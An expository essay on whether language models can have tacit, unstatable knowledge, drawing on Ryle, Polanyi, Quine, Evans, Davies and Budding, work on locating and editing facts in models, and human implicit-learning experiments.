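# Procedural competence that AI models use but cannot state

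## What it means to have a skill and be unable to state it

Procedural competence is the ability to carry out a task reliably, whether or not one can describe how. Most native English speakers say "a big red bus" rather than "a red big bus", but few could state the rule for ordering adjectives. Similarly, a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing) may follow a rule of grammar, a preference its developers trained into it, or a pattern in how people make choices, yet answer wrongly when asked about it.

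The easiest way to find out what a model knows is to ask it. If it fails to answer correctly, it may lack the knowledge, or it may have it in a form it cannot put into words. Philosophers argued about the human version of this problem long before language models, and many of the useful distinctions come from them.

### Ryle's regress

The modern debate begins with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945) distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. Knowing that Paris is the capital of France is knowledge of a fact, which a sentence can express, while knowing how to swim is an ability. Ryle complained that philosophers kept trying to explain abilities as knowledge of facts. On their account, a chess move is clever because the player first considered a rule for good moves and then followed it.

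His counterexample is a strong chess player who tells a weak opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all, can recite them, and still plays badly. He may fail to recall the right maxim at the right moment, recall it but not see that it applies, or see that it applies but not see how. A further rule about when to use the maxims raises the same problem, because he has to apply that rule too.

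In general form the argument is a regress. The reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* needs three premises:

- Whoever performs an action uses knowledge of how to perform it.
- Knowing how to perform an action consists in knowing some fact.
- To use one's knowledge of a fact, one must contemplate that fact.

Ryle argued that knowing how to do something does not consist in knowing facts. Suppose it did, and suppose that using knowledge of a fact required contemplating it. To park a car, a driver would have to contemplate a fact about how to park. Contemplating is itself an action, so she would also need to know how to contemplate, which would require contemplating a further fact, and so on, and she would never park. Since drivers do park, one of these assumptions is false, and Ryle rejected the first. He compared this to borrowing, because nobody could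 get a loan if nobody had any money to begin with.

Critics have often attacked the premise about contemplation instead. The philosopher Carl Ginet pointed out that a person leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door automatically. She acts on her knowledge that this opens the door, without having to put that fact to herself. If knowledge of facts can guide action that directly, the regress never starts, and knowing how might be knowledge of facts after all. Löwenstein tries to restore the argument in *Why Know-how and Propositional Knowledge Are Mutually Irreducible*. People can read a street sign without meaning to and still read it well or badly. In the same way, picking the right fact for a situation and applying it can go well or badly even when it happens automatically, so applying it must take skill too.

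The dispute is still open, but it does not undermine the modest conclusion that intelligent action cannot always depend on first considering a rule. Some scholars think Ryle never meant to show more than that.

### Knowing how as knowledge of facts

Stanley and Williamson (2001) make the best-known case for the opposite view in *Knowing How*, where they argue that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Part of their argument is grammatical. "Mary knows how to play the piano" has the same form as "Mary knows where to find a newspaper", and knowing where to find a newspaper is knowing a fact that answers a question. By the same reasoning, Mary knows how to play the piano if there is some way of playing that she knows is a way for her to play.

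A swimming pupil can watch a swimmer, hear from the instructor that this is a way he could swim too, believe it, and still sink. This is an obvious problem for the view that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact. Defenders answer that the pupil knows the fact by observation, while a swimmer knows it under what the literature calls a practical mode of presentation. Several philosophers find this obscure, and one worry is that the practical mode presupposes the ability it should explain. Carlotta Pavese has tried to make the idea more definite by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps so basic that the system can simply execute them.

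In a later paper, *Skill* (2017), Stanley and Williamson describe a skill as a disposition to form the right knowledge at the right moment. A good conversationalist knows that she should speak now and, a minute later, that she should stop. She needs no general formula for this, and without words like "now" and "this" she may be unable to express what she knows. They write that "not all propositional knowledge is discursive knowledge".

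In *Knowing That as Knowing How*, Piccinini and Hetherington (2024) instead reduce factual knowledge to know-how. They hold that knowing a fact means knowing how to represent it and use it to guide action. On their account, an agent's internal model of its surroundings can hold implicit knowledge, and the agent gains explicit knowledge once it can also use language. Language models fit this account awkwardly because they use language from the start but may still be unable to put into words something they do well.

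### Things people know and cannot tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". His later version, that we can know more than we can tell, is quoted more often. A cyclist may not know how she keeps her balance, or may be wrong about it, and still ride. A description of a friend's face will usually fit millions of other people, yet we can tell the friend from all of them at a glance. Polanyi argued that a skilled person relies on the details in order to attend to the whole. When attention shifts to the details, the performance suffers, as when a batsman looks at his bat and misses the ball.

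"Cannot tell" can mean that the person with the skill cannot put it into words, or that nobody could. Polanyi accepted that motion studies might reveal how cyclists balance, but he pointed out that people could ride before anyone had worked this out. The sociologist Harry Collins holds that the physics of cycling can be fully explained in principle. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) makes the stronger claim that tacit skills cannot be written down even in principle, because the variables involved continuously affect one another, rather than because there are too many to list. Whether or not that is right, a model's failure to describe what it does is a separate matter, and it can occur even when the rule fits on one line.

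### Why the practical question survives

One can find out what a given system can report without settling who is right about the nature of skill. If Ryle is right, a skill does not consist of unstated facts, and describing it takes an additional skill. He observed that a man may know how to behave but be bad at advising others, because giving advice also requires the ability to abstract, express and impress.

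If Stanley and Williamson are right, a skill involves knowledge of facts, but the skilled person may still be unable to state them. Stanley and Krakauer (2013) say so explicitly in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, using the philosopher Jerry Fodor's point that explaining is itself a skill, one that dogs and small children lack. Their example is a punch-drunk boxer who cannot usefully describe how he fights a left-hander, and can only swing his fists and say "this is how". Both camps therefore expect that some skilled performers cannot give the rule, and testing is needed to find out which ones.

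The quarrel does affect which terms to use. Tacit knowledge, in the sense useful for machines, is a structure inside a system that guides its behaviour as a rule would, though the system does not state the rule. Ryle would have disliked the term. He dismissed talk of "implicit" knowledge of rules as an evasion that let people keep reducing skill to knowledge of facts while admitting that nobody need acknowledge those facts.

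The objection has some force, because one can read an "implicit rule" into any regular behaviour. One answer is to ask for evidence about internal causes. The philosopher Martin Davies's criterion, for instance, is causal systematicity, which means that behaviours falling under one rule have a common internal cause. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), Davies denied that neural networks have tacit knowledge, while Budding argues that language models can acquire it.

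"Knowing how" also needs a weaker meaning for machines than most philosophers would give it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats Katherine Hawley's example of Susie, who tries to annoy Joe by smoking. She annoys him every time, but Joe does not mind the smoke. He is annoyed by her unconscious habit of tapping on the cigarette packet. Susie is able to annoy Joe, but philosophers on nearly all sides deny that she knows how to, because her success is not intentional. It is unsettled whether language models do anything intentionally, and testing their competence should not depend on the answer. For a machine, then, knowing how can just mean being able to do something reliably, whether or not the machine can describe how.

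### How a language model works

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "She poured the tea into a", it might give "cup" a probability of 0.6, "mug" 0.2 and "piano" almost nothing. To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

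The model gets its probabilities from training. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, developers run huge amounts of text through the model and adjust its internal settings, often many billions of numbers, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. They don't enter rules of grammar or facts about tea, which the model picks up only as far as they improve its predictions.

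The network turns input text into output probabilities through many layers of arithmetic. The intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input are its activations. Researchers with access to the network can record and change these activations much more easily than they could record and change the activity in a cyclist's brain.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likens it to teaching a student through practice and feedback. Fine-tuning changes the model's settings, while prompting leaves them unchanged and gives the model some text, the prompt, to continue. When the prompt is a question, the answer is the continuation. A basic language model has no separate channel for reports about itself, so it produces statements about its own behaviour by the same token-by-token prediction as everything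 else.

### An invented example: the shop's till

According to *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026), models for tables and time series store implicit dependencies that help them predict accurately.

Suppose developers train a small language model on general text with every passage about prices and marketing removed. They then fine-tune it on three years of a grocer's till records. Each line gives a date, an item, its price and the number sold that day, and the model learns to predict the last figure accurately. For a jar of coffee, it forecasts 39 sales at 3.05, 40 at 3.00 and 52 at 2.99. The cut from 3.00 to 2.99 adds twelve jars, although a one-cent cut elsewhere in this range adds almost none. The shop's real sales show the same jump at 2.99.

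An examiner now asks the model how shoppers respond when a price drops just below a round number. It answers that one cent makes no difference to them.

(The missing marketing text matters. An ordinary chatbot could recite the textbook point about prices that end in 99, and its answer would tell us nothing about what it had learned from the till.)

At least five things could explain the wrong answer:

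1. The knowledge is absent. The model may have memorised a single pairing, coffee at 2.99 with a figure near 52, and have learned nothing general about prices. In that case its forecasts for a packet of tea should show no jump between 4.00 and 3.99.

2. The knowledge is there but has no connection to verbal output. The jump turns up for tea and jam as well, so the model has a general regularity, but training only ever tied that regularity to the sales column. No example called for a sentence about it.

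3. The question format is unfamiliar. The model has seen till lines and running prose, and hardly any examinations. Given the opening words "Coffee sold better at 2.99 than at 3.00 because", it might continue quite sensibly. People show the same sensitivity. Polanyi tells how the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice, and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking. The usual term for the way a test draws knowledge out is its elicitation format.

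4. The answer is suppressed. Perhaps the developers also fine-tuned the model to avoid remarks about customers' foibles. It could otherwise put the regularity into words, but the bland reply from that training comes out instead.

5. The examiner's concepts do not match the regularity that the model uses. The examiner asks about shoppers and their responses. The model may rely on something closer to "the first digit in the price column went down", in which shoppers do not figure at all. Ryle imagined a skilled chess player who might not recognise his own maxims if a theorist of the game recited them to him. *Dancing with Deer* (2025), a paper on constructions in language, makes a similar point about tests of grammar: asking a model to label constructions mainly tests its explicit grasp of linguists' concepts, and its tacit knowledge of how people use those constructions needs another kind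 of test.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and the boundaries between them are not sharp. If one wording in a thousand brings out the right answer, it is partly a matter of taste whether to blame the format or the connection to words. Whether a failure counts as absent knowledge or mismatched concepts depends on what the examiner wanted to find. From the same forecasts, an examiner who asked for psychology can fairly conclude that the model has none, while one who asked whether it had learned the effect of a price ending would conclude that it had.

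Some of the explanations are easy to check. Forecasts for other products would show whether the regularity is general, and rewording the question would show whether its format caused the bad answer. It is harder to tell from outside whether the answer is suppressed or the knowledge behind the forecasts isn't connected to the model's answers, because in both cases the model forecasts well and answers badly however the question is phrased.

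The choice among the five may not matter much to the grocer, because in every case the model forecasts sales of 52 jars at 2.99. If he let a program use the forecasts to pick whichever of the three prices brings in the most money, it would pick 2.99, with forecast takings of about 155 a day compared with 120 at 3.00. The model's statement that a cent makes no difference would not affect the program's choice.

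### Four things a test may ask for

"Does the model know the rule?" is too loose a question to test, because it covers several different tasks. The till model could face any of these:

| Task | What the examiner does | What a correct response leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| State the rule | Asks how sales change as the price falls, and accepts a free answer | Whether the model's own forecasts follow the rule it has stated |
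| Recognise the rule among options | Offers four descriptions and asks for the right one | Whether the model guessed, which works one time in four, or could have found the words unaided |
| Predict its own behaviour | Asks what it would forecast for coffee at 2.99, then compares the reply with the actual forecast | Whether it has the general rule or only this one case |
| Apply the rule | Gives a till line with the last figure missing | Whether the model can put any of this into words |

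Articulation, which means putting into words the rule that one's behaviour follows, belongs to the first row. It is the hardest to score, since someone has to judge whether a free answer is close enough. Multiple choice avoids that judgement, but the options supply concepts that the model may never have produced itself. Polanyi reports that the British police used a similar method for witnesses who could not describe a face. The witness picked the nearest matches from a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, but the resulting composite picture could serve only as one clue among others.

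A model can predict its own behaviour without understanding it. Susie can correctly predict that Joe will be annoyed the next time she smokes, but her explanation is wrong. A model might likewise predict that it will give the figure 52 and wrongly attribute this to the weather. A self-report is faithful if it matches the model's measured behaviour. A general description must be tested on many cases, including some where the true rule and its likely rivals would give different results.

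Being able to apply a rule does not guarantee being able to state it, or vice versa. Ryle distinguished "museum" possession of knowledge from "workshop" possession. Someone with only the first may recite a list of road distances from Oxford but be unable to use them to work out a new one. When an experiment scores the two abilities separately and finds one without the other, the result is called a dissociation. The till model applies the rule but cannot state it. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) found the reverse pattern in a small model in a simulated market. Under standard conditions, the model described the correct strategy about 30% of the time but never carried it out.

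## When following a rule counts as tacit knowledge of it

The till model might follow a rule about prices just below a whole number or one about the first digit of the price. Both rules give the same forecast at 2.99, but they differ at 2.60, where the first digit is still 2 and the price is no longer just below a whole number. A few more forecasts at prices like 2.60 would show which rule the model follows. Other pairs of rules agree in every possible case. If a model's behaviour fits both rules in such a pair, it is hard to see what could make one of them the rule it knows.

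### Quine's challenge to Chomsky

The linguist Noam Chomsky held that native speakers have the rules of their grammar implicitly in mind, even though they cannot state them. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), the philosopher W. V. Quine asked how anyone could tell which rules those were. He imagined two schools in Denmark that teach English from different grammars, one based on Latin and the other more streamlined. The grammars are extensionally equivalent, meaning they allow exactly the same sentences, and the boys from both schools end up sounding alike.

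In Quine's terms, behaviour fits a rule if the rule describes it correctly. Both grammars fit the English of all the boys, just as the law of falling bodies fits a dropped stone. A rule guides behaviour only if the rule helps to cause it, and Quine thought this required a person who knows the rule and can state it. Each grammar therefore guides only the half of the boys who can state it. Neither guides native speakers of English, apart from scraps they remember from school. Chomsky's view needs an intermediate case, in which rules guide people who cannot state them.

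Quine was willing to be convinced that one of two equivalent grammars could guide a speaker while the other did not, but he asked for criteria, since there would have to be some observable difference. Her opinions about which sentences are grammatical cannot reveal it, because both grammars allow the same sentences. He suggested that the difference might show in which transformations of a sentence, or which inferences, she accepts.

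Quine argued that Chomsky's claim has content only if quite different grammars of similar complexity fit the same language. If only one reasonably simple grammar is likely to fit, its speakers probably all use that one, but then linguists can just look for the simplest grammar that fits, and talk of hidden rules adds nothing. Quine found it easy to believe that quite different grammars could fit, because mathematicians are used to deriving the same theorems from different axioms.

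Asking native speakers does not settle which of two grammars they follow. Suppose one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, and the other divides it into A and BC. A linguist who asks speakers which division is real does not yet understand his own question, because he has no test for what makes a division real. Even uniform answers would be hard to interpret. The psychologist Smith Stevens asked people whether one sound was twice as high as another, or half again as loud, and found that their answers formed a regular curve when plotted against the physical measurements. Quine could not tell whether the regularity came from how people hear or from how they use phrases like "twice as high". The same doubt applies to a language model, which may divide ABC in the standard way because it was trained on linguistics textbooks, regardless of which division, if any, it uses when it writes.

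### Evans's hundred sentences

The British philosopher Gareth Evans looked for evidence of tacit knowledge in how speakers gain and lose their abilities. His example is a language with ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence consists of one name and one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. If "a" names John and "F" means "is bald", then "Fa" means that John is bald. Wright (1986) examines this example at length in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*

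The debate that followed compares three theories of what the sentences mean:

- T1 has 100 axioms, one for each sentence.
- T2 has 21 axioms. Ten give the person each name stands for, and ten give the property each predicate expresses. The last is a rule of combination: a sentence is true if the person named has the property.
- T3 has 20 axioms, because it builds the combination into each predicate. Its axiom for "F" is that "F" together with any name is true if the bearer of that name is bald.

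All three theories give the sentences the same meanings, so anyone who understands the language fits all of them. Evans proposed reading such theories as claims about causes inside the speaker. If T1 describes her, she has 100 separate states, one behind her understanding of each sentence. If T2 describes her, she has 20 states, one for each word. Her understanding of each sentence then depends on two of these states together, and each state helps explain her understanding of ten sentences.

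A T2 speaker who has learned "Fa" and "Gb" can understand "Ga" the first time she hears it, but a T1 speaker has to learn it separately. If a T2 speaker forgets what "a" stands for, she loses ten sentences at once. A T1 speaker should lose her sentences one at a time, regardless of which words they share. Evans thought a good neurophysiological account would be decisive. Wright replied that scientists would need the evidence about learning and loss to decide which neurophysiological account to accept.

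Patterns of loss can mislead, however. The 2020 essay *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* recounts a counterexample by the philosopher Martin Davies. He imagined a speaker who stores the 100 meanings separately, in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Two kinds of nutrient feed the grid, and when the supply of one fails, the speaker loses all the sentences that share a name or all those that share a predicate. From outside, this looks the same as a T2 speaker forgetting a word. But the cells fail together because of how they are fed, which has nothing to do with the information in them.

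Davies therefore added evidence from revision. Suppose a speaker discovers that "a" names Harry and not John. A T2 speaker makes one correction and then understands all ten sentences containing "a" differently. The speaker with the grid has to correct ten cells, no matter what supplies their contents. Revision can even distinguish T2 from T3, which patterns of loss barely do. Suppose the community starts to use name-predicate sentences to describe how people were yesterday. A T2 speaker has to change one rule of combination, while a T3 speaker has to change all ten predicates.

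| | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of axioms | 100 | 21 | 20 |
| Sentences lost with one axiom | 1 | 10, or all 100 if it is the rule of combination | 10 |
| Axioms to change if "a" names Harry | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Axioms to change if sentences come to be about yesterday | 100 | 1 | 10 |

This largely answers Quine, because equivalent theories now make different predictions. It is less clear that the predictions are about knowledge of meaning. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* points out that some further quirk of the underlying mechanism might imitate the pattern of revision too. Wright asked why one should not keep T1 as the account of what the speaker understands and add that a single brain state lies behind all the sentences containing "a". That addition describes causes without mentioning what "a" means.

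Wright also noticed that Evans gave the speaker 20 states, although T2 has 21 axioms. The difference comes from how Evans defined tacit knowledge that "a" names John. The speaker has this knowledge if, for any predicate whose meaning she tacitly knows, hearing it with "a" leads her to judge that the sentence is true if and only if John has the corresponding property. Someone with this disposition can already combine names and predicates, so the extra axiom doesn't need a separate state. The definition for predicates mirrors the one for names, so each relies on the other. Evans acknowledged this, but Wright thought a proper description of a disposition should avoid it.

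### Davies's criterion

Davies later turned the idea into a general test that can apply to machines. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) sets out Davies's 1990 version, in which tacit knowledge lies between two more familiar ways of having a rule. The first is explicit representation. An old-fashioned expert system, for example, looks up the relevant rule in a written list before it answers. The second is mere conformity, which is Quine's "fitting". A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform to the rule that pointy ears mean a cat. If all the cats in its pictures also have slit pupils, it conforms equally well to a rule about pupils.

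A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slit pupils would distinguish between those two rules, but it would not show what happens inside the network. Davies's criterion, causal systematicity, concerns that internal process. A process is causally systematic relative to a pattern shared by several input-output pairs if one mechanism in the system acts as "a causal common factor" in producing all of them. The pattern has to be specified because the same system may be systematic relative to one pattern and not another. Evans's T2 speaker is systematic relative to sentences that share a name, while the speaker with the grid is not.

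Budding illustrates this with an invented network that completes sentences about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin". The network might have memorised every sentence separately, or it might have one internal process that handles every sentence about the Eiffel Tower and another for the Brandenburg Gate. The outputs could be identical. If an experimenter alters the shared process for the Eiffel Tower, all the answers about it should change, whereas altering one memorised sentence should change only that answer.

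Davies set two further conditions. The first, semantic description, is that the system's inputs and outputs must represent something. The second, syntactic structure, is that inputs of the same kind must share some physical property that the system responds to and that sends them all down the same causal path. In the landmark network, this property might be a pattern of activations that occurs whenever a sentence is about the Eiffel Tower.

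### Why Davies excluded neural networks

The networks Davies had in mind use distributed representation, in which many units together represent each item and each unit helps represent many items. In such a network, the pattern for a word can vary with context. For example, the network may produce somewhat different patterns for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". A program that manipulates symbols uses the same symbol in both phrases.

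Davies argued that if nothing is exactly the same in the two cases, nothing guarantees that the network handles them through the same process. The network therefore lacks the syntactic structure it would need to be causally systematic. On this view, a network may give the right answer about coffee every time, and so conform to the rule, without tacitly knowing the rule.

Requiring a common cause in the strict sense is a demanding standard. A network that correctly handles thousands of new sentences fails it, as does a table that lists the answers one by one, even though the table can't handle any sentence it doesn't list.

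### Budding's reply for transformers

Céline Budding accepts Davies's framework but argues that it allows transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to have tacit knowledge. A transformer's attention layers bring in information from earlier words, and its MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers further process the representation of each word.

She has little difficulty with semantic description, because a language model's inputs and outputs are words, which refer to things by convention. She leaves aside what it would take for the words to refer to anything for the model itself, since Davies did not spell that out either.

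Budding's main change is to the condition of syntactic structure. A language model turns each word into an embedding, a long list of numbers that defines a point in a space with many dimensions. Words with similar meanings get nearby points. Davies required inputs of the same kind to share an identical property, but Budding thinks that such inputs, including the two "coffees", need only have embeddings that lie close together, because the model can then detect their similarity and treat them alike.

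One could also defend her on stricter grounds. At its first step, a transformer gives a token the same list of numbers every time, apart from any information about its position, and the context changes those numbers only in later layers. So "coffee" enters the network as the same thing in both phrases. The weaker condition matters more for paraphrases that use different words, such as "the Eiffel Tower" and "the iron tower that opened in Paris in 1889".

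That leaves causal systematicity, which requires more than closeness at the input, because two neighbouring points could still lead to separate memories. Budding's evidence comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues, who in 2022 located facts in a language model and then changed them. To locate a fact, they gave the model a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and corrupted its activations until it stopped predicting "Paris". They then restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones made the model predict "Paris" again. This procedure, called causal tracing, pointed to MLP layers in the middle of the network.

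Their next step was to edit the weights there. They treated the layer as a memory in which a key, the representation of the tower, calls up a value, the tower's properties. In simplified form, the layer multiplies the key k by a matrix of weights W to give the value Wk. The editor chooses a new value v′ that makes the model answer "Berlin" and replaces the weights with

W′ = W + (v′ − Wk)uᵀ,

where u is a vector chosen so that uᵀk = 1. The key for the tower now gives v′. For any other key q, the output changes by (v′ − Wk)(uᵀq). The change is nearly complete if q is almost the same as k, and close to nothing if uᵀq is close to zero. A good edit should therefore carry over to other sentences about the tower and leave the Brandenburg Gate where it was.

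According to Budding, this is largely what happened. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Berlin, the model described walking past the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. Edits to a single sentence usually carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts alone. Both scores were below 100%, so the model is not systematic for every input. But Budding considers it systematic enough to count the edited part of the network as a kind of causal common factor, and she concludes that there is preliminary evidence of tacit knowledge in at least some language models.

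### Editing a fact and finding it

An edit in one part of a model can change a fact that was not stored there. Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the experiments in 2023 and, as Budding reports, found that edits in other locations worked about as well. The place where causal tracing locates a fact may therefore not be the best place to edit it.

A successful edit shows that something written at a certain point in the network can control the answer, but not that the unedited network got the answer from there. Similarly, a shop can give callers new opening hours by correcting its files or by telling the receptionist what to say. Callers hear the new hours either way, however they phrase the question, so their reports do not show where the shop kept the old ones.

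An edit might also carry over to paraphrases for a reason that would not satisfy Davies's criterion for tacit knowledge. A network could have memorised each sentence about the tower separately, with every memory triggered by the same signal for "Eiffel Tower". Changing that signal would change all the answers together, much as cutting off a nutrient supply wipes out a whole row of Davies's grid. Meng and colleagues made their change at the last token of the tower's name, which all paraphrases that use the name share.

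None of this refutes Budding, because Davies asked for a common cause but did not require it to fit into one layer. Budding suggests that the network may store a fact redundantly across several layers, so that tracing finds only part of it. The Eiffel Tower edits would then still be evidence of a common cause, but weak evidence about what it is. A more direct test would trace many paraphrases in the unedited network and check whether the same components matter for all of them and for no other facts. This may be difficult, because the same units are often involved in several unrelated processes. Budding's doctoral thesis, *What do language models know when they know language?* (2025), develops stricter criteria for when an intervention reveals a common cause. It applies them to two methods and again finds preliminary evidence, for at least one of them.

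The example is also limited because it comes from GPT-J, an early language model, and concerns single facts. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" answers one question that can be asked in many ways, while a rule of grammar applies to sentences about any subject. The model can also state where the Eiffel Tower is. Budding calls knowledge tacit if an observer cannot read it directly off the system and needs considerable interpretation to find it, so a model can have tacit knowledge in this sense of something it can readily state. Davies's criterion can show that a rule has a common cause inside a model, but a separate test is needed to find out whether the model can put the rule into words.

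### Whether such a state is knowledge

Some philosophers would accept the common cause and still refuse to call it knowledge. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, introduced the term subdoxastic for states that help produce a person's beliefs without being beliefs themselves. Someone with no training in grammar can learn from a few examples to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. She believes that a new sentence is grammatical, but she cannot say how she reached that belief. The state that stores the grammatical information is subdoxastic.

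Another of his examples comes from vision. The researcher Béla Julesz showed people two copies of a random pattern of black and white dots, one to each eye. When he shifted part of one copy sideways, that part seemed to float in front of the rest or lie behind it. The viewers could not say why, although something in them must have registered the mismatch between the two images.

Stich named two features of beliefs that subdoxastic states lack. One is access, meaning that a normal, cooperative adult who believes something will generally say so when asked. He allowed an exception for cases where some mechanism blocks the answer, as psychoanalysts suppose. If developers trained a language model to avoid a topic, its knowledge of that topic might count as blocked belief under this exception, but a regularity that training never connected to words would still be subdoxastic.

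In experiments by E. H. Hess, men found a photograph of a girl more attractive when a retoucher had enlarged her pupils, but they generally could not identify the difference. Some might have noticed it if asked about her pupils, but Stich thought that the question would then have caused a new belief rather than uncovered an old one. Likewise, when a model answers a leading question correctly, it may have worked out the answer on the spot.

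The other feature is inferential integration. A belief can combine with almost any other belief to produce a new one, whereas subdoxastic states are largely cut off from such reasoning. Evans had a similar objection to treating his own axioms as beliefs, and Wright explains it by comparing a rat with a person. A rat that has been poisoned by a food avoids it, and its "belief" about the food never leads to anything else. A person who believes that a substance is poisonous can avoid it, keep it from her family, give it to an enemy, or take small daily doses to build up resistance, depending on what else she believes and wants.

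Like the rat's state, a tacit axiom about the word "a" serves only one project, in this case contributing to the understanding of sentences with "a" in them. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* quotes Evans, who called such a state "inferentially insulated from the rest of the subject's thoughts and beliefs".

He added that the speaker need not have the concepts a theorist uses to describe that knowledge. A child may form relative clauses correctly without any idea of what a relative clause is, but it seems impossible to know that Paris is the capital of France without some idea of what a capital is. The essay concludes that tacit knowledge has no connection with reasons, justification or concepts, and so is not knowledge of any kind.

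One reply, from Waights Hickman's *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*, is that speakers' knowledge of semantic facts and principles is available to their reasoning and is part of what makes them competent. She calls this knowledge implicit rather than tacit. If she is right, Evans's argument starts from a false assumption about human speakers, though it might still apply to other systems.

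Wright instead gives up the claim that the system believes the rules it follows. To explain how a homing pigeon finds its way, one could write a program that computes a direction to fly from whatever the pigeon can sense, then find out how the bird's nervous system carries out that program. This explanation does not require the pigeon to believe the program, or its internal states to correspond one to one to the program's axioms. Wright admitted that it was unclear what it takes for a system to "embody" information in this way. Miller's chapter *Tacit Knowledge* (1997) argues that the proposal depends on the account Wright meant to replace, because one can say which program the pigeon embodies only by requiring the structure of the theory to mirror the causes of the ability, as Evans and Davies did.

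Budding uses the word "knowledge" because Davies and many AI researchers do, and claims only that such states explain what a model does. This is enough for most practical purposes, including deciding where to intervene. But evidence of tacit knowledge in her sense is not evidence that a model believes or understands anything.

A person can also have conscious access to a principle without integrating it with her other beliefs. *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, a later essay with the same title as Stich's, describes someone who can consciously judge that a certain principle of syntax holds. She also believes that if it holds, then Chomsky is mistaken, but she is not disposed to conclude that he is. A model might likewise state a rule correctly without being able to reason from it, so its answer would not show that the rule is available for other uses.

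An examiner can test how isolated the state is in each case. The edited fact about the Eiffel Tower does not look very isolated, because the model combined it with the location of the Brandenburg Gate to describe a walk, though one such description is thin evidence. For the till model, an examiner could ask which price would bring in the most money, or ask it to plan next week's coffee order. If the jump at 2.99 affects only the sales column, the model's grasp of prices is about as inflexible as the rat's grasp of poison.

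## Human experiments on learning that people cannot report

Davies's criterion concerns causes inside a system, which are hard to observe in people. Since the 1960s, psychologists have also studied tacit knowledge through what people do and report. They make up a regularity, expose participants to it without mentioning it, and measure whether the participants' behaviour comes to follow it. Then they ask the participants what they noticed.

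Arthur Reber coined the term "implicit learning" in 1967 for learning that people cannot report. In *Implicit learning*, Dienes and Berry (1997) use it for cases in which a person learns the structure of a fairly complex situation, without necessarily intending to, and finds the resulting knowledge hard to express. In many experiments, people perform well but report little. Psychologists still disagree about what these people know, largely because they disagree about how to test it.

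### Four experiments

Reber used an artificial grammar, a small set of rules for stringing letters together. One can draw such a grammar as points joined by one-way arrows, each marked with a letter. Following the arrows from the entrance to an exit and writing down each letter produces a grammatical string. In a much-used example reproduced in Perruchet's *Implicit Learning* (2008), MTTV and VXVRXVT are grammatical, but MXVT is not, because X cannot directly follow M.

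Reber had participants memorise some grammatical strings without telling them that the strings followed rules. He then told them that there were rules, but not what they were, and asked them to sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical ones. Participants sorted 69% correctly according to Dienes and Berry, or 79% according to Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*. Both figures are above the 50% expected from guessing, so the participants had learned something, but they could not state the rules.

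Later experimenters measured how much of this knowledge people could put into words. Mathews and colleagues (1989) stopped participants after every ten strings and asked them to write instructions for somebody else. People who received only the instructions did better than chance, but always worse than those who wrote them. Dienes, Berry and a colleague (1991) calculated that participants would have scored 53% by following their own stated rules, compared with the 63% they actually scored.

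In the serial reaction time task, which Nissen and Bullemer introduced in 1987, a light appears at one of four places on a screen and the participant presses the key below it as fast as she can. Participants soon became faster if the lights followed a repeating ten-step sequence, but not if the order was random. Those trained on the sequence slowed down again when the experimenters switched them to a random order. Two years later, Willingham, Nissen and Bullemer looked separately at people who had noticed no pattern or could give no more than three steps of it. Their responses still sped up by nearly 100 milliseconds, about half the gain of the people who could reproduce the whole sequence.

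Berry and Broadbent (1984) had people manage a simulated sugar factory. On each turn, participants chose how many workers to employ, and the computer showed how much sugar the factory made. They tried to reach a target output and stay there. Output depended on the previous turn's output as well as on the workforce, so the same number of workers could produce different amounts. Practice improved people's performance but not their answers to a questionnaire about how the factory would respond. When Berry and Broadbent asked participants how they had done the task, many protested that they were "unable to put it into words".

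In contextual cueing, a visual search task that Chun and Jiang introduced in 1998, participants look for a letter T among many Ls and report which way it points. Half of the trials reuse a small set of arrangements, typically 12, and the other half use new ones. Participants are not told that some arrangements repeat. Over hundreds of trials, they become faster at finding the T in the repeated arrangements than in the new ones. By the end of Chun and Jiang's second experiment, the difference was 50 milliseconds. The 14 participants then had to say which arrangements they had seen before. They said yes to 39% of the repeated ones and 35% of the new ones, according to a reanalysis by Meyen, Vadillo and colleagues (2023), *No evidence for contextual cueing beyond explicit recognition*.

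### Asking for the wrong information

Shanks and St. John reviewed the experiments with grammars, lights and factories and concluded that none had convincingly shown unconscious learning. They proposed two requirements for any test of awareness. The first, the information criterion, is that the test must cover the information that actually improves the person's performance.

Suppose a participant in Reber's experiment never learns the grammar. She notices that some pairs of letters appear often and that strings start with M or V, and she sorts many new strings correctly by accepting those made of familiar pieces. When the experimenter asks her for the rules, she can't give a useful answer because she doesn't know them. He concludes that her knowledge is unconscious, but she might have listed the letter fragments she used if he had asked for them.

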